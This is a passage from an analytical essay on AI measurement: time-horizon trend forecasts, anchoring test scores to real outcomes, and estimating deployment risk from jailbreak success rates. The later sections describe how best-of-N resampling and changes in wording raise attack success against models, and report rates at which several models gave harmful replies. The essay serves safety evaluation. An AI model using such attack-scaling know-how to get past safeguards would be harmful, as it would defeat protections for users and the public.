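| Quadratic, speeding up | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

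Kwa objected that METR has data back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss repeated the analysis with all the data, and the four paths still fitted about equally well. He also doubts that the early models are useful for forecasting. Even a small amount of curvature makes a large difference over long periods. Kwa cites a forecast by the AI Futures group in which the predicted arrival of an automated programmer ranges from 2028 to 2050, depending on which plausible value is assumed for how quickly growth accelerates.

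In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that growth might already be slowing. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, and its steepest point fell in June 2025. With horizons measured in minutes, the S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

However, this comparison is biased towards the S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm of minutes. If a curve predicts three minutes for a model whose true horizon is three seconds, the squared error in minutes is about 9. If it predicts 144 minutes instead of 160, the squared error is 256. The early models therefore have almost no effect on a fit in minutes, while a fit in logarithms gives a 60-fold error far more weight than a 10% one. Ge and colleagues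 acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their curves have more parameters, and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them. They present levelling off as a plausible alternative, not as a forecast.

Later results count against this particular S-curve. A curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. This one is steepest in mid-2025, when the best models had horizons of about two hours, so it should level off at around four. Within two months of the paper, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and even the lowest of Barry's corrected estimates was about five. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

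Ge and colleagues also proposed a more flexible explanation, in which a model's horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning. The product can look exponential until the last technology levels off, because each new one is still rising steeply when the one before it levels off. In their fit, the reasoning curve is steepest in June 2026, and the forecast stays close to METR's until July 2026, then levels off.

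METR intends to keep updating its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but Nguyen and Fithian note that the plot ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, before these forecasts diverge. METR's tasks are also poorly suited to showing which forecast is right. None takes people more than 30 hours, so a model could keep improving after its horizon became too long for the test to measure.

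### Work that human time does not sort

All of these results come from software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using computer programs. Kwa reports that horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. Time can still be a good yardstick where horizons are shorter, as long as success falls steadily with task length.

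The method works badly when task length only weakly predicts success. METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding, and questioned whether a time horizon was meaningful there. Nguyen and Fithian also cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

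When the relationship is this weak, small improvements can greatly lengthen the horizon. Suppose a model succeeds at 55% of one-minute tasks and 45% of ten-hour tasks, with a logistic curve in between. Its 50% horizon is about 24 minutes. If its success rate rises by five percentage points on tasks of every length, the horizon increases to ten hours. With a slope of 1, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same improvement would lengthen the horizon by only about 22%.

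Tasks may have a consistent order of difficulty for AI models even if human working time correlates poorly with the models' success. Some other property of a task may predict success better, and Nguyen and Fithian suggest that this could be the case in robotics.

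## Checking the form against outcomes outside the test

Human working time predicts AI success well for some kinds of work and badly for others. Before relying on this or any other score for a new purpose, an analyst should compare it with the outcome she cares about. For example, a company that buys AI models to save staff time can record how much time each model saves and see how that amount changes with the model's score. The company can observe hours directly, whereas early thermometer makers had no independent values of temperature to check their readings against. The comparison gives the right form only for predicting hours saved, and the form for another outcome may differ.

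### The procedure on invented data

The check has five steps:

1. Choose an outcome that played no part in building the metric. If the test's designers picked questions because they predicted time saved, agreement between the two would prove little.
2. Collect pairs of scores and outcomes over a wide range of scores.
3. Fit a flexible curve that may take any shape as long as it never falls.
4. Fit simpler forms (a straight line, a logarithm and a step) to the same cases, and compare how well they all predict cases that the analyst held back.
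5. Report any range of scores in which the flexible curve is flat.

Suppose a translation agency tests 11 translation programs and scores each one by how many of 100 difficult passages it translates correctly. The agency then assigns the programs to its translators at random and records how many minutes each program saves per hour of work. The figures are invented.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
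|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved per hour | 1 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 |

The agency holds back the programs with scores of 6, 12, 24 and 48, then fits each form to the other seven. The best straight line is 6.6 + 0.19 × score, and the best logarithmic curve is 2.9 + 2.4 × log₂(score). The best step predicts 3.5 minutes saved below a cutoff between scores of 2 and 4, and 12.6 minutes above it.

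The agency builds the flexible curve from the seven observations. Time saved falls from 11 to 10 minutes between scores of 8 and 16, so the agency replaces both values with their average, 10.5, and then joins the points with straight lines.

| Score of held-back program | Actual minutes saved | Straight line | Logarithm | Step | Flexible curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 12.6 | 10.3 |
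| 12 | 11 | 8.8 | 11.4 | 12.6 | 10.5 |
| 24 | 13 | 11.1 | 13.7 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 48 | 16 | 15.7 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 16.0 |
| Average error | | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

The logarithm is the best of the three simple forms. Each doubling of the score saves about 2.4 more minutes per hour, so the agency should chart scores on a logarithmic axis. But the flexible curve is almost flat between scores of 4 and 16. The logarithm predicts a rise of nearly five minutes over that range, but all five programs in it saved 10 or 11 minutes. The agency should therefore not pay more for a program that scores 16 than for one that scores 4. With only five programs, the flat stretch could be due to chance, so it would be worth testing more programs there.

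Holding back cases matters because a flexible curve always fits the cases used to build it at least as well as a rising straight line does. A real study would repeat the split several times and hold back all versions from the same developer together, since such versions tend to resemble each other.

Too much flexibility can make predictions worse. METR tried a separate flexible curve for each AI model's time horizon, and these curves predicted no better than a logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian think their own flexible curve did better because all the models shared it.

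### How a scale can widen or close a gap

Economists who study schools have developed this kind of check furthest. Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt reported that Black and white children in the United States start kindergarten, at about age five, with similar scores, but that Black children fall well behind by third grade. This suggested that something in the first years of school caused the gap.

Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, examined how much this finding depended on the scale. They used reading scores for 11,414 children from a national survey and searched for the smooth, order-preserving rescalings that made the gap grow the most and the least. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations.

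| Scale | Gap at start of kindergarten | Gap at end of third grade | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

In a second survey, the gap grew from 0.25 to 0.61 on the original scale but shrank from 0.24 to 0.06 under one rescaling. For this survey, Bond and Lang could adjust the value of each score separately, and the most extreme scales were nearly step functions. They considered such scales implausible but noted that tests with "proficiency" cutoffs work similarly.

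They then tried to narrow the choice by looking for scales on which early scores best predicted later ones. In the first survey, this raised the correlation between kindergarten and third-grade scores from 0.54 to 0.62. The gap still grew, by 0.26, but only after first grade. In the second survey, they chose the scales on which a vocabulary test at age three and a reading test in kindergarten agreed most closely. On the resulting reading scale, the gap shrank slightly between kindergarten and third grade. The method could not settle the question, partly because the outcome was another test score whose scale was just as arbitrary.

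### Scores in years of education

Test scores have no natural metric, so Cunha and Heckman (2008), in *Formulating, Identifying and Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation*, set the scale of children's skills by estimating how those skills affect adult outcomes. Adult outcomes such as years of education have units that do not depend on a test designer's choices.

Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, replaced each test score with the average number of years of education that children with that score eventually completed. In their illustration, children who score 10, 11, 12 and 13 go on to complete 11, 11.1, 11.3 and 12 years. Over one year, Sally's score rises from 12 to 13 and Billy's from 10 to 12. The gap between their scores falls from two points to one, but the gap in predicted education grows from 0.3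 years to 0.7.

Bond and Lang built the real scale using data on 3,853 children from the second survey whose education they could follow past age 22. They then applied it to the full sample of 7,343 children, who had taken tests between kindergarten and seventh grade.

The first results again showed a growing gap, but this was misleading because of errors in the tests. A five-year-old's score depends partly on luck, so the best prediction for a child with a very low score is closer to the average than the score suggests. When we average over thousands of children, the luck cancels out, but the individual predictions have already moved towards the overall average. The gap between the groups therefore looks too small. Under simple assumptions,

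gap on the education scale = R × true gap,

where R is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between children. If half of the variation is luck, a true gap of one year appears as half a year. Bond and Lang estimated this shrinkage for each grade with the help of an earlier test, on the assumption that the errors in the two tests were unrelated. Then they corrected the gaps for it.

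| Test | Kindergarten, uncorrected | Third grade, uncorrected | Kindergarten, corrected | Seventh grade, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.55 years | 0.67 years | 1.24 years | 0.89 years |
| Reading (recognising words) | 0.20 years | 0.60 years | 0.64 years | 0.68 years |

After the correction, neither test shows a growing gap, and the narrowing in mathematics could be due to chance. Bond and Lang concluded that the gap had seemed to widen mainly because tests for young children are less accurate, not because of the choice of scale. They also found that a few measures of family circumstances explained much of the gap, and in some cases all of it.

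An analyst of AI progress could make the same mistake. If older benchmarks were noisier than recent ones, differences between older models would shrink more on a scale of predicted outcomes. Progress would then appear to speed up even if it had been steady.

The anchored score measures where children with a given kindergarten score usually end up, not what they can do at age five. Suppose low scorers of all backgrounds tend to go to worse schools and fall further behind as a result. The kindergarten scale already includes that later disadvantage, so the gap in anchored scores would stay constant while the gap in actual skills grew. A constant gap means only that neither group did better or worse than its early scores predicted.

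### A different form for each outcome

Nielsen (2019), in *Test Questions, Economic Outcomes, and Inequality*, compared several outcomes for the same test. He used data on roughly 10,000 young Americans who had answered 105 mathematics and reading questions around 1980, and whose education and earnings a survey had recorded ever since. The relation between score and outcome had a different shape for each outcome:

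| Outcome | Shape of the relation with the usual test score |
|---|---|
| Finishing high school | Steep at low scores, nearly flat at high ones |
| Finishing college | Nearly flat at low scores, steep at high ones |
| Logarithm of wages at age 30 | Close to a straight line |
| Wages at age 30 in dollars | Increasingly steep |

The first two shapes make sense because different pupils are close to each goal. A few extra points can decide whether a weak pupil finishes high school but will rarely get him through college. Most strong pupils will finish high school anyway, so extra points matter more for whether they finish college. Someone who wants to know whether weak pupils are catching up could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which outcome they use, even with perfect data.

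Besides having the wrong shape, the usual score gave many questions the wrong weight. Nielsen weighted each question by how well it predicted an outcome, given the answers to the other questions. When he chose the weights to predict wages or lifetime earnings, the gaps between Black and white test-takers were 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations larger than on the usual scale, but the mathematics gap was about 0.2 standard deviations smaller when he chose them to predict college completion.

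Nielsen's weights also often moved people up or down the ranking by 10 to 20 percentile points, which no change to the functional form could do. If two people with the same total score have very different prospects, the analyst has to change what goes into the score, because a different curve between score and outcome would still give both people the same predicted outcome.

Moreno-Medina, Nielsen and Rodriguez repeated the exercise in *The Anatomy of a High-Return Question* (2026), using more than 3,500 questions from Texas school tests and about a billion answers linked to adult earnings. Weighting by earnings made the gaps between white pupils and Black or Hispanic pupils about 45% larger. Some questions predicted pay much better than others. Among pupils who were in eighth grade in 1996, a correct answer was associated with about 10% higher earnings a decade later on some questions and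 over 50% higher earnings on others. These are correlations, so teaching pupils the answer to a question that strongly predicts pay would not necessarily raise their pay.

Weights based on past earnings can also go out of date. Moreno-Medina and colleagues found that the mathematical skills most exposed to automation tended to predict earnings best, though the measure of exposure they used predates generative AI. If machines take over more of the work that uses these skills, the skills may be worth less to today's pupils.

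The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar weakness. It gives more weight to benchmarks that separate models sharply, regardless of how well they predict useful work. An index with weights based on time saved might rank the models differently, although nobody could estimate dozens of weights reliably from a handful of models.

### AI scores and useful work

AI researchers often don't collect the data needed for such a check. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a review of 84 papers on AI evaluation. Of these, 83% reported technical performance, 30% included evaluations centred on people, and only 15% did both. A paper that reports only one can't show how the two are related.

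Caban also describes an experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues replaced simulated customers with real ones. In the benchmark they used, an AI agent helps shoppers who are usually played by a language model. They recruited people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the shoppers instead. The simulation underestimated the agent's success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so it exaggerated the effect of difficulty. For example, a simulated success rate might fall from 70% on moderate tasks to 30% on hard ones while the real rate fell only from 60% to 40%. A straight line with a gentler slope could fit this pattern, but so could many curves, because two levels of difficulty are too few to distinguish them.

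The relation also differed between groups of users. Agents succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the simulation was less accurate for the former group. A single curve for all users would hide these differences, so an evaluator should fit a separate curve for each main group when there are enough data.

Comparison with real work can also show that a scale's zero is in the wrong place. In another study that Caban cites, agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks. An agent that scores 38% on those tasks may therefore be useless, so one that scores 76% is not twice as useful.

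Even a direct measure of work may not be proportional to what a company wants. Suppose programmers who use an AI model write four times as much code but release only 1.5 times as much finished software. The amount of code is then a poor linear measure of finished software. The amount released might grow by about 22% with each doubling of code, or it might stop growing beyond some point. To find out which, the company would have to compare teams that write different amounts of code.

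### From time horizon to time saved

A longer time horizon doesn't translate directly into time saved. According to METR, estimating the time saved requires data on how long people spend instructing an AI model, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. METR suggests that records from coding software or screen recordings could provide these data.

A simplified, invented example shows what shape to expect. A programmer has many one-hour tasks. For each one, she spends 10 minutes instructing a model and checking the result, and if the model fails, she does the whole task herself. If the model succeeds with probability P, she saves an average of 60P − 10 minutes per task. The values of P in the table come from METR's curve with a slope of 1.

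| Time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks | Average time saved per task |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 17% | 0 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 20% | 2 minutes |
| 1 hour | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 4 hours | 80% | 38 minutes |
| 16 hours | 94% | 46 minutes |
| 64 hours | 98% | 49 minutes |

If the model's horizon is below 12 minutes, using it takes more of her time than it saves, so she is better off without it. Between 15 minutes and 4 hours, each fourfold increase in the horizon saves another 18 minutes, so a logarithmic form fits well. Above 4 hours, the gains shrink because she can never save more than 50 minutes on a one-hour task. A study that covered only the middle of this range would support a logarithmic form and miss the flat parts at both ends. The savings could also keep growing if she gave the better models longer tasks.

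### Why a good fit can mislead

The conclusion can also depend on how the outcome is measured. Suppose three successive models save a translator 30, 45 and 52.5 minutes on work that used to take her an hour. The savings grow by 15 minutes and then by only 7.5. But the work now takes her 30, 15 and 7.5 minutes, so her output per hour is 2, 4 and 8 times what it was. An agency with a fixed amount of text to translate should count minutes saved, while one that can sell every translation it produces should count output. The same choice arises with wages, since Nielsen found a nearly straight line for the logarithm of wages and a curve for wages in dollars.

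A narrow range of scores can make different forms indistinguishable. If all the models score between 50 and 60, a logarithmic curve and a straight line that agree at both ends differ in between by only about 2% of the total rise, or about 14 seconds if the rise is 10 minutes. If the scores run from 1 to 64, the two forms differ by more than a third of the rise in the middle. Adding one very weak model to a comparison can therefore be more informative than adding ten at the frontier.

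Comparisons over time can also mislead, because almost everything about AI has grown. Suppose a capability index gains 10 points a year and the revenue of AI companies triples every year. The logarithm of revenue will form a straight line when plotted against the index, but so will the logarithm of anything else that triples every year, such as the number of books about AI. Revenue might have grown because of lower prices or more salespeople rather than better models. Holding back the most recent years to test the fit wouldn't reveal this if both trends continued.

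Customers also take time to adopt a new model. If a model stays the same for three years while its revenue doubles each year, the same score corresponds to three different revenues. When developers keep releasing better models, the delay is harder to see, and an analyst may credit the newest model with revenue from customers who signed up because of an older one.

An experiment avoids both problems. If an employer randomly assigns current and older models to similar workers in the same month, general growth and slow adoption affect all the groups equally. The employer can then measure how time saved varies with the score for those workers and tasks. Revenue data are useful for studying how much customers will spend, but spending also depends on prices, competition and habits, so revenue is weak evidence about the functional form of capability.

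## Attack success and rare failures: from a test rate to risk in use

Serious failures are rare, and a safety evaluator wants to prevent even the first one, so she can seldom compare test scores with real failures the way an employer can compare them with the time workers save every day. She has to estimate the risk from a failure rate on a test, such as the share of prompts that produce dangerous instructions. Risk is usually not proportional to that rate, and it also depends on how many people use the model, how often they can retry, what the test counts as a failure, and how much harm each failure does.

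### At least one failure in many uses

If each use of a model fails independently with probability p, all k uses go well with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

P(at least one failure in k uses) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table compares a model that fails once in 100,000 uses with one that fails once in 10,000.

| Uses | Expected failures, p = 1 in 100,000 | Chance of any | Expected failures, p = 1 in 10,000 | Chance of any |
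|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 100 | Almost certain |

A test with 100 prompts would probably show no failures for either model, but their risks over 10,000 uses are very different. An evaluator would need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing the worse model fail at least once.

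The expected number of failures, k × p, is the right measure if the harm from each failure adds up, as with the wrongly answered customer emails. The chance of at least one failure is more suitable if the first one does nearly all the damage, as when a model reveals a trade secret. The two measures are almost equal when they are small, but they diverge as k × p grows. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, and puts the chance of at least one harmful reply a day at roughly 1. The expected number is 1, but the chance of at least one is 63%, because some days have several harmful replies and others have none.

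The logarithm of p is useful when nobody knows how widely people will use the model. If a company accepts a 1% chance of at least one failure, it can use the worse model in the table about 100 times and the better one about 1,000 times. Each tenfold cut in p allows ten times as many uses at the same risk. But the logarithm can mislead once the number of uses is known. Cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1% is a single step on a logarithmic scale, and so is cutting it from one in a million to one in ten million. Over a million uses, the first cut prevents 90,000 failures on average and the second prevents 0.9.

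### Asking the same question again

The formula works with an average p if each use has a new, randomly chosen prompt. It gives the wrong answer when people repeat the same prompts, because some prompts are much more likely to cause a failure than others.

Angell and colleagues gave five models the same 313 forbidden requests, without any tricks to get around the models' training. They compared a single reply, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, with 10,000 randomly sampled replies. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply.

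| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen also switched ranks after about 1,000 replies per request, with Llama becoming the less safe model. An automated judge marked the replies, and its mistakes add up just as the models' failures do. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a request that never produced a harmful reply would still have a 63% chance of counting as a failure after 10,000 replies. The last column is therefore reliable only if the judge almost never makes this mistake.

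Sampling so many replies takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also drew replies from a deliberately less safe version of each model and corrected for the difference. If the less safe version gives a particular harmful reply with a probability of 1 in 10 and the original gives it with a probability of 1 in 10,000, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk in public use.

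### How exponential curves add up to a power law

Researchers who study jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, have found a regular pattern in repeated tries. If a request counts as a success when any of k tries works, the average success rate often follows

−ln(average success rate) ≈ a·k^(−b),

with constants a and b. When most requests have succeeded, the left side is close to the share that has not, so that share falls as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this is puzzling. A single request with success probability p remains unanswered after k tries with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, and so much faster than any power law.

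They confirmed the exponential curves on individual items, using earlier data on 159 harmful requests and 128 mathematics problems. The power law comes from the spread of p across requests. In the invented example below, the average first-try success rate is always 50%, but the distribution of p across requests varies.

| Tries | Unanswered if p is 50% for every request | Unanswered if p is spread evenly from 0 to 100% | Unanswered if p is mostly near 0 or 100% |
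|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% |
| 100 | Almost none | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | Almost none | 0.1% | 1.8% |

For the even spread, the unanswered share is the integral of (1 − p)^k over p from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). After 100 tries, nearly all the remaining requests have p below a few per cent, so each further try succeeds on a smaller share of those left, although each request still follows its own exponential curve. The last column uses a beta distribution with both parameters equal to one half, which puts more requests at p close to zero and makes the decline even slower.

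Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). This explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a success rate that rose faster than a power law. It answered every harmful request within the number of tries allowed, so there was no group of very resistant requests to slow the rise.

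The theorem applies to very many tries and an unlimited supply of requests. With a fixed list of 159 requests, the curve must eventually become exponential again, once only the most resistant request is left. If a model would never answer some requests, the curve levels off below 100%. With 10,000 tries, nobody can tell a probability of zero from one in a million, so extrapolating far beyond the data is risky.

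The spread makes useful forecasts possible over shorter ranges. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), Feng, Liu and colleagues assumed that p follows a beta distribution, whose first parameter, α, is then the exponent. The share of requests still unanswered after N tries is about the share after n tries multiplied by (n/N)^α. In the last column of the table, α is 0.5, so going from 100 to 1,000 tries multiplies the unanswered share by 0.32, reducing it from 5.6% to 1.8%. With data from 100 tries, this formula predicted actual success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline.

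Success on one try doesn't show which attack is the greater threat to a model. Feng and colleagues tested two methods against GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that did worse on the first try had overtaken the other by 15 tries. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a request as a success only if all k tries work, which has probability p^k if each try works with probability p. If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across requests, 91% of requests succeed at least once in ten tries, but only 9% succeed every time. Counting any success suits an attacker who can recognise a useful answer and discard the rest, while requiring every try to succeed suits one who needs a process to work unattended.

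### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

A developer may want to know how dangerous the worst prompt will be among the many that users send after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from a much smaller test. They call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, and they distinguish three measures of risk:

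- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability above a chosen cutoff.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure if each prompt gets one reply, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Suppose 1,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 0.1%. The worst-query risk is 0.1%, and no prompt exceeds a cutoff of 50%, but the aggregate risk is 63%. The aggregate risk would be the same if one prompt had a probability of 63% and the others had zero. The developer could then remove most of the danger by fixing that prompt, whereas fixing a single prompt in the first case would achieve almost nothing.

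To forecast the worst prompts, Jones and colleagues assume that −ln p falls as a power of n, where p is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For example, suppose −ln p is 8 at n = 100 and 4 at n = 1,000, so p is 0.03% and then 1.8%. If −ln p keeps halving with each tenfold increase in n, it will be 2 at n = 10,000 and 1 at n = 100,000, so p will be 14% and then 37%. An evaluator could therefore use a test of 1,000 prompts to forecast that about 1 prompt in 100,000 will work more than a third of the time, even though no prompt in the test came close to that rate.

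Jones and colleagues tried this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts per substance. They mostly measured the probability that a model would write one particular sentence, because they could calculate it without sampling replies. They fitted the line to the ten highest values among 100 to 1,000 prompts, then used it to predict the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

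How good these forecasts look depends on how the error is measured. The average absolute error was always below 0.02, but most of the probabilities were tiny, so even a forecast that was wrong by a large factor could have a small absolute error. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the average error was 1.7, equivalent to a factor of 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a minority of very large misses probably accounts for much of that average. A simpler method, which assumed a bell curve for −ln(−ln p), had an average error of 2.4 on the same scale and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the original forecasts.

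In a smaller but more realistic trial, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. They correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases. All these trials drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when they fail. This matters because *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that estimates of how often models consume extreme amounts of resources varied substantially with the source of the prompts.

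Underestimating a danger may also do more harm than overestimating it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares several penalties for estimates of rare events. The table shows what three of them imply for a true probability q.

| Penalty | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, in units of q² | 0.8 | 81 | 1 |
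| Squared error of the base-10 logarithm | 1 | 1 | Infinite |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 6.7 | 1.4 | Infinite |

When the true probability q is small, squared error barely penalises an estimator that always answers zero. The Itakura–Saito loss, q/e − ln(q/e) − 1 for an estimate e, penalises underestimates more than overestimates, but it is infinite at e = 0, so it can't compare estimators that sometimes return zero. Parulekar and Liu therefore propose a version with a large finite penalty at zero and an adjustable weight on underestimates. When they compared two estimation methods on small language models, the less biased one usually scored better under symmetric penalties, but the one that tended to overestimate could score better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily.

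### Refusals and useful answers

So far, each reply has been either a success or a failure for the attacker. Many studies of jailbreaks drew this line at refusal, so any reply that did not explicitly decline counted as a success, including nonsense. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, instead graded how much a reply would help someone with the forbidden request. A language model records whether the reply is a refusal and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

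(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing reply with no useful content.

Souly and colleagues checked this and other automated scores against human judgement. Five people rated each of 1,361 replies from 0 to 1, and the median rating served as the true value. The table shows four of the methods. Bias is the average amount by which a method's score exceeds the human rating, and the last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the jailbreaks matches the human ranking.

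| Method | Bias | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for words of refusal | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| Asking a model whether the reply is a refusal | +0.35 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| HarmBench (a trained yes-or-no classifier) | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

Scoring jailbreaks only by whether the model refused ranked them roughly in reverse order. Souly and colleagues traced this to a loss of ability. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals also tended to make models worse at answering, both when a model without safety training was given forbidden requests and when GPT-4o was given ordinary exam questions.

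Grading itself was probably only a small part of the improvement, because HarmBench also gives a yes-or-no answer and matches human judgments almost as well as the graded score does. Checking for harmful content rather than for refusal matters most.

A graded score also isn't necessarily linear in harm. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the replies were complete and the rest useless, or that every reply was half useful. If half a set of instructions is no help to anyone, only the first case is dangerous. Researchers often convert the grades back into a yes or no, but they use different cutoffs. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) counts any score above 0 as a failure and keeps 0.5 as a stricter cutoff, while Angell and colleagues required 0.75. A reply with ratings of 2 and 1 scores 0.125, which is a failure under the first cutoff but not under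 the other two.

The cutoff above 0 particularly favors the attacker, because doubtful cases get the higher rating under the scoring instructions reproduced in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025). At a cutoff of 0.5, the score still agrees well with human judgments. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) rechecked it on 1,360 of the original replies and found a kappa of 0.81, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). Raw agreement would be misleading for rare failures. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a judge that calls everything harmless agrees with people 99.9% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

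### When two success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of the first condition is a study that reported success on 89% of requests for a new method and 31% for an older one. The study scored the older method on one reply per request and the new one on the best of 392. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. When they sent Llama 2 a different set of plain requests, 50 times each, 83% of the requests succeeded at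 least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

They also found that changing a model's settings could raise the success rate over 49 tries while the single-try rate stayed near 20%. The spread of p explains this too. If a fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate is 20% after any number of tries. But if every request has a 20% chance on each try, the rate rises from 20% after one try to almost 100% after 49.

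Errors by the judge can violate the second condition. Let α now be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with a true attack success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates can still be 46% and 60% if the judge makes different errors on each system. In their example, it recognises 76% of the first system's successes and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless replies, while for the second system these figures are 90% and 30%. They therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method.

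False alarms matter even more when real failures are rare. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. If a developer cuts the true failure rate from 1% to 0.01%, the measured rate falls only from 1.9% to 1.0%. A hundredfold improvement looks like a reduction of less than half, and plotting the measured rate on a logarithmic axis doesn't correct this. The evaluator could solve the formula for α, but at such low rates a small error in the estimated FPR would produce an error larger than α itself.

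A high success rate is also weak evidence of danger when few of the test prompts ask for something clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from an earlier benchmark. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

### When each failure does more harm

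Even a perfectly measured failure rate leaves out the size of the harm. Fogelson and colleagues suggest multiplying the two. If a model misbehaves in a share ε of cases, and the harm per case grows by a factor r each year, expected harm after t years is

H = ε × r^t.

In the invented example below, the failure rate halves every year while the harm per failure triples.

| Year | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Expected harm per 10,000 uses |
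|---|---|---|---|
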